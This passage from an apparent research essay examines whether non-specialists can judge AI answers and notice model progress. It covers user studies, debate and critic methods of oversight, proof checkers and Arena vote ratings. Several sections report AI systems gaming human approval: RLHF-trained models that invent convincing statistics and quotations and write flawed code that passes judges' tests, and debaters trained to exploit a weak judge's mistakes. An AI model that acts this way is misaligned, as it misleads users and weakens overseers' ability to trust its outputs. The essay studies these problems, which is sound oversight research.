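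Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted answers with long explanations more than answers with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none (a discrimination of 0.08 and 0.14), a difference that could easily be chance. People also trusted an answer much more if it began "I am sure" than if it began "I am not sure". That would be reasonable if the wording reflected how likely the model was to be right, but here it didn't, which probably helps explain why discrimination was lower than in the first experiment.

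Good prose might have a similar effect. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023) had about 100 physics students in Göttingen rate answers to three mechanics questions. Each question had four answers, all labelled as ChatGPT's, but one was a correct solution written by the researchers. The other three came from the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, and all were wrong, incomplete or misleading. Students who thought an answer was well written also tended to rate it as more accurate, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.60. The influence could run in either direction, since an explanation that makes sense to a student will also seem clearer. The students' accuracy ratings still differed considerably between the answers after allowing for the quality of the language.

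A more serious possibility is that training makes models more persuasive when they are wrong. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and then train the model to earn higher ratings. If raters miss certain kinds of error, the model may learn to make those errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, checked whether this happens under ordinary training, without anyone intending it. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the name of the method.)

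They had people judge answers that small models, with about 7 billion parameters, gave before and after this training. One task used questions about long reading passages, with two possible answers each. Thirty-five experienced readers, including teachers and editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, which was programming, ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

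| Task and training signal | $f$ before training | $f$ after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of answers to such questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues summarise these results as increases of 24.1% and 18.3%, but these figures are percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted wrong answers about 50% to 60% more often. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points although the models had hardly become more accurate, and a user would have taken that rise for progress.

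On the reading task, the models after training invented statistics and quotations that the judges found convincing, and no longer contradicted themselves halfway through an argument. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges thought of, whereas the untrained model's typically failed the first one. The students spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, but still made more mistakes.

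After one version of the training, the readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. Either they accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones (negative discrimination), or the model was wrong more than half the time and they accepted most of its answers.

Given an hour, the readers could have checked each answer against the passage without specialist knowledge, so the experiment is about judges who are short of time. Most chatbot users are short of time too, but the effect may be smaller for those who aren't. The models also misled people far less often when Wen and colleagues trained them on whether answers were correct. Developers now train heavily on tasks whose results a computer can check, so these figures are a poor guide to how much today's models mislead people in mathematics or programming. They may be more relevant to fields where human approval is still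 the main training signal.

### Judges with some training

The students in Göttingen were learning the subject they were judging, and they had learned more about some of the three questions than others. The first question was whether a solid or a hollow cylinder rolls down a slope faster, and most of the students had seen the solution in an exercise a few weeks earlier. The students rated the accuracy of the correct answer at 4.0 out of 5, compared with an average of about 2.1 for ChatGPT's three answers.

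The third question, which was new to most participants, asked why scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water gather in the middle after someone stirs the water and takes out the spoon. Friction slows the water near the bottom, which sets up a secondary flow that runs inwards along the bottom and carries the paper with it. One of ChatGPT's answers attributed this to a "buoyancy effect" and said that the scraps settle in the middle because of the "natural balancing of the currents", but it gave no mechanism that would move them there.

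According to the paper's abstract, students rated this answer "just as good as the sample solution", but the detailed results show that they rated the correct solution slightly higher, a statistically significant difference. They rated the other two ChatGPT answers lower, including one that claimed paper becomes less dense as it absorbs water. So even on an unfamiliar question, the students could reject answers that contradicted physics they knew. The answer they rated almost as high as the correct solution was vague and gave them little to reject.

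On the first two questions, students who expected to do well on such a question in an exam saw a larger difference between the correct solution and ChatGPT's answers. On the third, the size of the difference did not depend on what students expected. Dahlkemper and colleagues relied on the students' own estimates of their knowledge, which are a rough measure at best. The handful of physics staff who rated the answers saw larger differences than the students did on all three questions.

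*Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (Selden and Selden, 2003) reports interviews with eight American undergraduates a few weeks into their first course on writing proofs. Each read four short arguments by earlier students for the theorem that if $n^2$ is a multiple of 3, then so is $n$. Only one of the four was a proof.

The most deceptive argument proved the converse of the theorem instead of the theorem itself. It assumed that $n$ was a multiple of 3 and showed that $n^2$ must be one too. The algebra was simple and correct, apart from a slip in the last line. At first, four of the eight students accepted the argument and only two rejected it. One student said that she "liked it" and could "see it better than the rest". Overall, the students noticed many local faults, such as the same letter standing for two different numbers, but often missed problems with an argument's structure.

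| | First judgment | Final judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the real proof ($h$) | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Accepted a faulty argument ($f$) | 8 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Discrimination | 0.29 | 0.75 |

At first, students could also say they were unsure, which counts here as not accepting the argument. Over an interview of about an hour, the share of correct judgments rose from 46% to 81%. The interviewer, who was also their teacher, asked them to explain their reasoning and answered general questions about how proofs work, but never told them which arguments were valid. Selden and Selden attribute the improvement mainly to these exchanges and to further reflection. The study used only eight students, one theorem and a single real proof, so the exact figures mean little.

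The students improved, whereas the freelancers grew more confident in wrong answers as they did their research. One plausible reason is that the students could check these proofs using only what was on the page and what they already knew. Two of them had proved the theorem themselves beforehand. A freelancer checking a point of evidence law had to find outside facts and decide which were relevant. The students also had no reason to assume that the arguments were usually right.

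### Correct answers that users pass over

Most of the mistakes described so far were wrong answers that people accepted, but in a large medical trial, many users failed to benefit from correct ones. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of a patient at home. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had drawn up the correct answers. Some participants could consult one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

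The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time on average when the researchers gave them the full descriptions directly. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than people without a chatbot. They were also no better than people without a chatbot at deciding what to do.

Much of the loss happened before users had an answer to judge. Users often left out important symptoms, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations. That is still about twice as often as users named one in their final lists. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users' final lists contained an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct. If every condition on those lists had come from the model, users would have kept about 69% of its correct suggestions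 and 56% of its wrong ones, a discrimination of roughly 0.13. However, some of the conditions were surely the users' own ideas.

A few users explained how they had decided. One said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another used a better method, holding back some of the symptoms to see whether they would fit the condition the model proposed. Bean and colleagues also found two users who described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither user could have known from their own conversation how unreliable the advice was.

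People with medical training seem to benefit much more from using a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial with 68 medical students, those with access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with a model made the correct diagnosis and none of the others did. Medical students presumably know which findings to report and can tell whether a diagnosis fits those findings. But the trial doesn't show that they were good judges of the model's answers, because if the model was nearly always right, students who copied it would have done just as well.

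### How far discrimination is from zero

Where these studies allow an estimate, non-specialists' discrimination is low but above zero.

| Judges and answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|
| Online participants, exam and trivia answers (Steyvers and colleagues) | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| The same kind of participants, long explanations with varied wording | 0.08 |
| Online participants, law, surgery and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues) | about 0.20 |
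| Members of the public, medical suggestions (Bean and colleagues) | roughly 0.13 |
| Mathematics undergraduates, first judgment (Selden and Selden) | 0.29 |

These figures are averages over questions people knew something about and questions they didn't. A person who knows a fifth of the answers and can't judge the rest at all will have an average discrimination of 0.2. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants scored 55% on two-option questions before they talked to the model, which corresponds to knowing about 10% of the answers. That knowledge alone would give a discrimination of 0.10, half of what they achieved. On exam questions like those Steyvers and colleagues used, people without specialist knowledge score about 35%, which corresponds to knowing 13%. After removing what people already knew, discrimination on the remaining questions is about 0.05 to 0.1. This is a rough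 estimate, since it assumes people either know an answer or have no idea.

So discrimination may well be close to zero when a non-specialist has no relevant knowledge, but none of these experiments shows that it is exactly zero. None of them used research-level answers like the review of cuprate experiments, where readers would know even less. Except possibly in the rheumatology trial, the AI answers came from models of 2022 to 2024, whose mistakes were probably easier to spot than those of current models.

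People struggled to judge the answers in these experiments even though the researchers asked the hard questions for them, so failing to ask hard questions is not the only reason people miss progress. A user who judged as well as the participants in the first study by Recchia and colleagues would need about 300 answers from each model to notice reliably that accuracy had risen from 40% to 90%. On unfamiliar questions, where discrimination may be as low as 0.05, the user could need thousands.

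## Experiments that give the non-specialist help

A second AI could help non-specialists judge an AI's answer by pointing out its errors. A specific, correct criticism is often much easier to follow than a whole derivation. If this help made people good enough at telling expert-level answers from weaker ones, anyone willing to use it could see expert-level progress.

### Debate between two advisers

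In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* as a method of scalable oversight. Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers, and a person who doesn't know the answer decides between them. Irving and colleagues expected the honest side to usually win because they assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this with questions about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. Each debate went as follows:

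1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and estimates how likely each is.
2. Two debaters, who have the whole story, each write an opening statement of up to 750 characters for their assigned answer. Up to 250 of those characters can be quotations, which the software marks as genuine.
3. The judge comments, asks questions and revises the estimates.
4. The debaters reply in turn. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the judge stops the debate, at a small cost in points for each extra round.

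Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. In other sessions, the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% with a single adviser. Dishonest advisers fooled them in 40% of cases. In about half of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge never got a dishonest adviser to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent in a debate could quote.

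Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument. A second AI picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. In further tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. As models become more persuasive, debate might therefore keep working, while a user who hears only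 one side might be misled more often.

### Missing facts and missing training

The judges in these two experiments lacked facts rather than skills, since anyone who reads English can understand a passage from a short story once somebody has found it. Expert-level questions often require specialist knowledge to interpret the evidence as well. In a debate about cuprates, one side could accurately quote a neutron scattering measurement, the other could reply that neutron scattering doesn't probe pairing symmetry, and a lay reader would still not know which side was right.

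Michael and colleagues acknowledge that hiding a text creates only a "limited notion of expertise gap". Khan and colleagues say their results depend on verified quotations, because without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story to fit the wrong answer.

Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate generally beat a single adviser. But when the debaters had no text that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

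Carro and colleagues ran their own experiment with human judges and no hidden text. The questions covered ten developments in science and technology that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Among people who had a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

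Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps human judges and a single adviser doesn't. However, the debate group started below chance, which left it more room to improve. Two other groups also read debates before discussing the question with other people or with AI models. They started near 50% and reached 63% and 54% after reading, but neither gain was statistically significant.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer benefit on a more familiar subject. In the study, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 with advice from copies of GPT-4o that could cite relevant sources. Debate between advisers raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single adviser left it at about 60%. People who started with the right answer switched about half the time when a single adviser argued for the wrong one. Overall, participants ended up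 agreeing with roughly 84% of the advisers' right positions and 63% of their wrong ones.

The table compares the four studies. Each judgment was between two options, so an accuracy of $a$ corresponds to a discrimination of about $2a - 1$.

| Study | What only the advisers had | Accuracy, single adviser | Accuracy, debate | Discrimination, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 78% | 88% | 0.76 |
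| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The story | 74% | 84% | 0.68 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | The story | 80% | 78% | 0.56 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources | 60% | 70% | 0.40 |
| Carro and colleagues, main debate group | No extra text | 49% | 58% | 0.15 |

The studies differ in many other ways, but debate seems to help most when the judge needs a fact that a debater can show. A user would need about 26 debates per model to notice that accuracy had risen from 40% to 90% if discrimination were 0.76, and about 700 if it were 0.15.

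These experiments also favor debate because the single adviser it is compared with is wrong half the time. Real chatbots choose their own answers and are usually right. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 95% of the time will be right more often than any group of judges in the table. Recchia and colleagues note that an adviser free to pick its own answer is hard to beat reliably. In their first study, showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Deferring may therefore produce more right answers than judging debates, but a user who only defers can't notice when the model improves.

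A wider gap in ability may also weaken debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap between the overseer and the system it oversees. But oversight became less successful in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Critics that point to the error

A simpler kind of help is a single AI *critic* that reads an answer and lists suspected errors. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues found that people who read AI-written critiques of a summary spotted about 50% more flaws than people working alone. Judging a summary takes no specialist training, though, so this result is weak evidence about whether critiques help non-specialists judge answers in chemistry or physics.

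*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, built from 191 questions in the most selective part of GPQA. Each question has two worked solutions, one correct and one flawed. An AI drafted the solutions, and specialists, most with PhDs, revised them. The specialists tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-specialist who had time to search the web, and they marked the step where the first error occurred. Each critic had to decide whether a solution was correct and, if not, where it went wrong.

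| Critic | Flawed solutions caught | Correct solutions wrongly flagged | Flawed solutions where it named the right error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96% | 45% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 42% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 34% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 46% | 31% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 58% of the correct solutions and 8% of the flawed ones, a discrimination of 0.50. Unaided non-specialists do far worse on unfamiliar questions. But Claude's false alarms become a bigger problem as the answers improve. If 90% of a model's answers are correct and Claude performs as it did in this test, about four out of five answers it flags will be correct. The reader then has no good way to choose between a fluent answer and a fluent objection to it.

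Critics also caught many flawed solutions without naming the right error. This matters little to someone who only wants a verdict, but it could mislead a reader who tries to follow the criticism. Some of these mismatches come from the scoring, since even an AI that saw the correct and flawed solutions side by side agreed with the specialists about the first error only 74% of the time.

Arguments that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason were harder still. When Recchia and colleagues tested critics on such arguments about computer programs, the best critic identified the problem 24% of the time, and human programmers did so 26% of the time. All these critics date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones are probably better. The errors in the science solutions were deliberate and may differ from those models make on their own.

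### Checking research proofs piece by piece

A research proof can run to dozens of pages, and one bad step can invalidate it. Translating the proof into a formal language for Lean to check can take months or years. Two methods from 2026 use AI to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, but without the guarantee that formal checking provides.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) has an AI rewrite a proof as a series of short modules. Each module lists its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. The AI then checks one module at a time, assuming the results that module relies on are correct, and a final step determines which reported errors matter.

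In one competition proof, an early result showed only that a set of numbers could not contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later step assumed this meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set $\{1, -2\}$ satisfies the first condition but not the second. This error is easy to miss in a long proof, but the rewritten version put the early result right next to the step that misused it.

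Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on three sets of proofs:

- On 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, eight runs together found about 90% of the faulty steps.
- On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, eight runs missed roughly 40% of the known errors. The false alarms are hard to count, because the papers may contain other errors that the authors never mentioned.
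- On 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof that specialists had refereed, one run found 66% of the 24 errors the referees had identified. About 23% of the errors it reported matched nothing in the referees' reports.

When asked to check the First Proof solutions directly, the same model found 54% of the errors, with a similar rate of false alarms. The difference is only about three errors. The test also left out proofs the referees disagreed on, which are probably the hardest to check.

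*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI checker for specialists who don't have time to read all the AI-written proofs they receive. Rejecting a valid proof could mean losing a discovery, so the checker must reject as many invalid proofs as it can while staying within a limit on how many valid ones it rejects. One AI looks for possible errors in the whole proof, then in smaller and smaller parts of it. A second AI checks each possible error 16 times, voting each time on whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The checker rejects the proof if any possible error gets enough votes.

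This relies on a specific criticism being easier to check than a whole argument, which Nie and colleagues tested directly. A model separated valid from invalid First Proof solutions with an AUC of 68% when it judged whole solutions, but it separated serious suspected errors from the rest with an AUC of 90% when it judged specific errors. However, a stronger AI, not a specialist, had decided which errors were serious.

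The research-level test used 94 solutions to First Proof problems, of which 35 were valid. While rejecting at most 5% of the valid solutions, the checker rejected between 58% and 62% of the invalid ones, depending on the model and its training. Valid solutions made up 37% of the original set and slightly under 60% of those that passed the check.

Nie and colleagues chose the rejection threshold using the same solutions they tested it on, which makes the result look better than it would on new solutions. They also set a threshold using 100 separate competition solutions. That threshold worked well on new competition solutions, rejecting 4% of the valid ones and 78% of the invalid ones. They did not report a similar check for research proofs.

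However, they deliberately used fairly weak models. With stronger ones, the method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints they examined, and specialists confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions of all 11 still held after revision, but a non-specialist who read only that a checker had found a real mistake in each paper could easily have concluded that the results were wrong.

### Whether help only moves the problem

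One objection is that the user must now trust the critic. Someone who can't tell whether a derivation is right may be equally unable to tell whether a criticism of it is right. If they accept the second AI's verdict anyway, they are still deferring to an AI.

But a critic, unlike a new answer, can have a track record. Specialists can mark a set of answers once, and anyone can then compare the critic's verdicts with the marks. This gives the critic's own true and false acceptance rates, $h$ and $f$. A user who knows these rates can estimate the share of a model's answers that are correct from the share $A$ that the critic accepts, by rearranging the formula for the accepted share:

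$$p = \frac{A - f}{h - f}.$$

Suppose a critic accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, roughly as the proof checker by Nie and colleagues did. If it accepts 62% of an old model's answers and 89.5% of a new model's, the estimated share of correct answers has risen from 40% to 90%. About 40 answers from each model would usually be enough to show the improvement. The user doesn't have to understand any of the answers, and the critic can misjudge many of them. The user still defers to specialists, but other specialists can check their marks.

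This is probably the best way for a non-specialist to measure progress on questions like those specialists have already marked. It works only if the marks are right and the critic's rates are the same on the new answers as on the marked ones.

Specialists' marks are sometimes wrong. Nie and colleagues re-examined a set of competition solutions and found that five of the 42 that specialists had marked valid were not. One of the five, about a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, wrongly assumed that every cut runs all the way across. If a rectangle has one piece on top and two side by side below, the cut between the lower two stops partway.

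The critic's rates also change with the difficulty of the questions. With the same model and the same 5% limit, the checker by Nie and colleagues rejected 70% and 85% of invalid solutions in two sets of competition problems, but only 58% in the research set. The method by Barkallah and colleagues likewise missed far more errors in research papers than in competition solutions. Testing either checker only on competition problems would therefore overstate how well it works on research.

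Training can also change the rates. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which AI debaters trained with a weaker AI judge became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Nobody has measured the critic's rates on questions harder than any that specialists have marked, so the estimate could be badly wrong there. Suppose a new model is still right only 40% of the time on such questions, but its errors are subtle enough that the critic accepts 80% of them instead of 40%. The critic would then accept 86% of the model's answers, and a user relying on the old rates would conclude that the model was right 84% of the time.

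## What millions of user preference votes do and do not register

Preference votes need no answer key, so people can cast them on questions that no specialist has graded. The best-known voting site opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a visitor types any prompt and reads answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor then votes for one answer, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting.

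The site turns these votes into a rating for each model using the Bradley–Terry method, which dates from 1952. The method assumes that a model's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. On the scale the site displays, which works like chess ratings, the probability that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Arena picks the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. On 22 November 2026, it had 9.24 million votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and the model in 15th place had 1,493. A 34-point lead gives $1/(1 + 10^{-34/400}) \approx 0.55$, so the leader would win about 55 of every 100 votes against the 15th-place model.

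### How much information the votes carry

Chiang and colleagues compared the votes with more careful judgments. They took a random sample of 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Llama 2 13B, and another sample of comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them, and spent three to five minutes on each comparison checking facts with a search engine.

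The site's users preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 81% of the time and to GPT-3.5 76% of the time. The students preferred it more often, 82% to 89% of the time. So the site's users got the order right but understated the gap.

Users and students agreed on 73% to 83% of individual comparisons, which Chiang and colleagues consider high. But much of this agreement came from both groups usually preferring GPT-4 Turbo. Two people who chose it that often would agree 67% to 75% of the time even if their choices were otherwise unrelated. So the votes were good evidence of which model was better, but weak evidence of which answer was better in a given comparison.

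Users disagreed with the students more than the students disagreed with each other. Chiang and colleagues think this was mostly because users made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The students were not specialists in every subject that came up, so the test mainly shows what users miss when they don't check facts.

Ratings also broadly follow results on tests with answer keys. Epoch AI combines many such tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

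| Model | Released | Epoch index | Place on Arena, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 248 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 168 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 95 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 119 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 113 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.6 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.3 | 10 |

The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.86, where 1 would mean identical orders. Seven models are too few for a precise figure, and some of the versions or settings differ between the two lists. Newer models also tend to rank higher on both lists, so anything else that improved with each generation, such as clearer formatting, would correlate with the index too. Still, someone who followed only the votes would have known that models improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026, but would have been less sure how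 models released close together compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, is ahead of o3 and GPT-5 on Arena but behind both on the index.

### Length, formatting and citations

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o mini reached the top three on Chatbot Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributed this partly to its use of lists and line breaks, and partly to Claude 3.5 Sonnet refusing too many requests.

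The researchers who ran the site, a group called LMSYS, then estimated how much style mattered. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added the difference in style between the two answers to the rating formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma z)}}.$$

Here $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the models' ratings, in units of about 174 points on the displayed scale. For length, $z$ is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, measured in standard deviations, and $\gamma$ is how much that difference affects votes. LMSYS estimated $\gamma$ at 0.249 for length and at about 0.02 to 0.03 each for lists, headers and bold type.

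If two models are otherwise equal and one answer is one standard deviation longer, the longer answer wins about 56% of the time. That advantage is worth 43 rating points, more than the 34-point gap between first and 15th place in November 2026. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The correction may remove some real quality along with the style. LMSYS points out that working through a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it more likely to be right. The data came from ordinary votes, not an experiment that varied only length, so the formula can't separate the two effects. The site later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site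 now also corrects for a preference for the left-hand answer in comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats.

None of these corrections involves checking whether an answer is true. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked people to compare answers that contained deliberate flaws. The participants rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

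*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models that could search the web. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. Checking whether a page supports a claim often takes no special training, so some of these users could probably have found the problem if they had opened the links.

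Developers can tune models to what voters like. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that LMArena described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Wen and colleagues had already shown that training for approval can raise approval without making answers much more accurate.

Companies could also test several versions privately and publish only the best result, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises. In December 2025, a model with 1,111 votes on LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had a margin of error of 21 points either way. If a company tested ten equally good versions with that many votes each, the best score would be about 16 points too high through luck alone.

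### Hard prompts and expert users

Users can't notice that a model is better at hard questions if they don't ask it any. Chiang and colleagues had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on Python game programming but only 53% on film recommendations.

*Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (LMSYS, 2024) reports that about 20% of the prompts LMSYS rated met at least six of its seven criteria, which include complexity, domain knowledge and technical accuracy. That share probably overstates how often specialist training matters, because the criteria also include specificity, creativity and real-world use. A detailed request for a marketing plan might meet six of them. Arena describes its main text ranking as a test of "everyday chat", and it classed about 16% of the votes in November 2026 as creative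 writing.

In November 2025 the site added a stricter category, Arena Expert, which includes only the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared ratings in this category with general ratings on 1 December 2025. In the general ratings, xAI's Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 1,465 to 1,460, so users would have split almost evenly between them. On expert prompts, Claude led by 1,545 to 1,440, a 105-point gap that corresponds to winning 65% of votes between the two.

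LMArena chose this pair because the contrast was so large, and most models' ratings changed much less. Reasoning models typically gained 15 points on expert prompts, and other models typically lost 9. Some models were exceptions, such as o1-preview, a reasoning model that lost 11. The comparison also changes both the questions and the voters, so Claude's lead could come from harder questions, from voters who are better judges of the answers, or from both.

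Counting only votes on technical prompts doesn't always separate the leading models more clearly. According to Arena, the top 15 models in late 2026 were within 22 points of each other on software and IT prompts, compared with 34 points on all prompts. This may be because all of these models handle most software questions well, so users see little difference between their answers.

GPT-6 Astra was 15th on those software prompts and outside the top 15 overall. Yet ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports record scores on a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, and OpenAI announced two new results on the gaps between prime numbers when it launched the model. Few people ask a chat site about prime gaps, and a model can excel at such questions without being the most pleasant to chat with.

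### A precedent in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation found similar problems with crowd judgments before chatbots became popular. In 2018, a Microsoft team had bilingual crowd workers rate Chinese-to-English news translations one sentence at a time. Their ratings of the team's machine translations did not differ significantly from their ratings of translations by professionals.

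*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) re-examined that result and found that the professional translations did contain significantly fewer errors. Whether raters noticed the difference depended partly on who they were and how much of the text they saw. For example, if a system spells an official's name differently in consecutive sentences, each sentence can look fine on its own. The paper also notes that the studies supporting the use of crowd workers tested older, weaker systems. Crowd workers who can spot garbled sentences may not be able to rank newer systems that no longer produce them.

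*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) then reported a much larger test of leading systems from a 2020 translation competition. Professional translators marked individual errors with the whole document in view. They ranked the systems quite differently from the competition's crowd workers and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic scoring programs came closer to the professionals' rankings than the crowd workers did.

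The professionals who marked errors had a different task from the competition's crowd, so training may not explain all of the difference between the two rankings. Freitag and colleagues also had professional translators and crowd workers rate translations on the same scale, with the document in view. This comparison separates the effect of the raters from the effect of the task. Collecting more ratings from the same crowd would not have removed any blind spots its members shared.

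### When votes stay flat

Users may be no more satisfied with AI than before because they now expect more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that users judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

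Chen and colleagues, who could identify voters only by internet address, found that the same voters became harsher over time. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. The trend persisted after the researchers controlled for the difficulty and language of the prompts, but the data did not include the prompts themselves, so they may have missed some change in what people asked.

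The models on the site improved considerably. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score 78% against an average one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 rating points. But the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site hardly changed, going from 19.4% to 20.6%, so user satisfaction alone would not have revealed the improvement.

Direct comparisons between models avoided this problem. Even as users became harsher in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in pairs where neither model had changed. But comparisons measure only relative quality. If every model improves equally, their win rates against each other stay the same, so progress shows up only when new models are compared with old ones.

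Even then, a flat vote share need not mean flat capability. Suppose hard prompts make up a share $s$ of all prompts, and a new model raises the share of correct answers to them from $p_1$ to $p_2$. The two models do equally well on everything else. A voter who accepts one answer and rejects the other picks the accepted one, and otherwise chooses at random. The new model's share of the votes is then

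$$W = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s\,(p_2 - p_1)(h - f)}{2}.$$

The table shows the effect of raising accuracy on hard prompts from 40% to 90%. Each entry gives the new model's lead in rating points and roughly how many direct votes it would take to detect that lead reliably.

| Discrimination ($h-f$) | Every prompt is hard | One prompt in five is hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 points, 13,000 votes | 2 points, 320,000 votes |
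| 0.20 | 35 points, 800 votes | 7 points, 20,000 votes |
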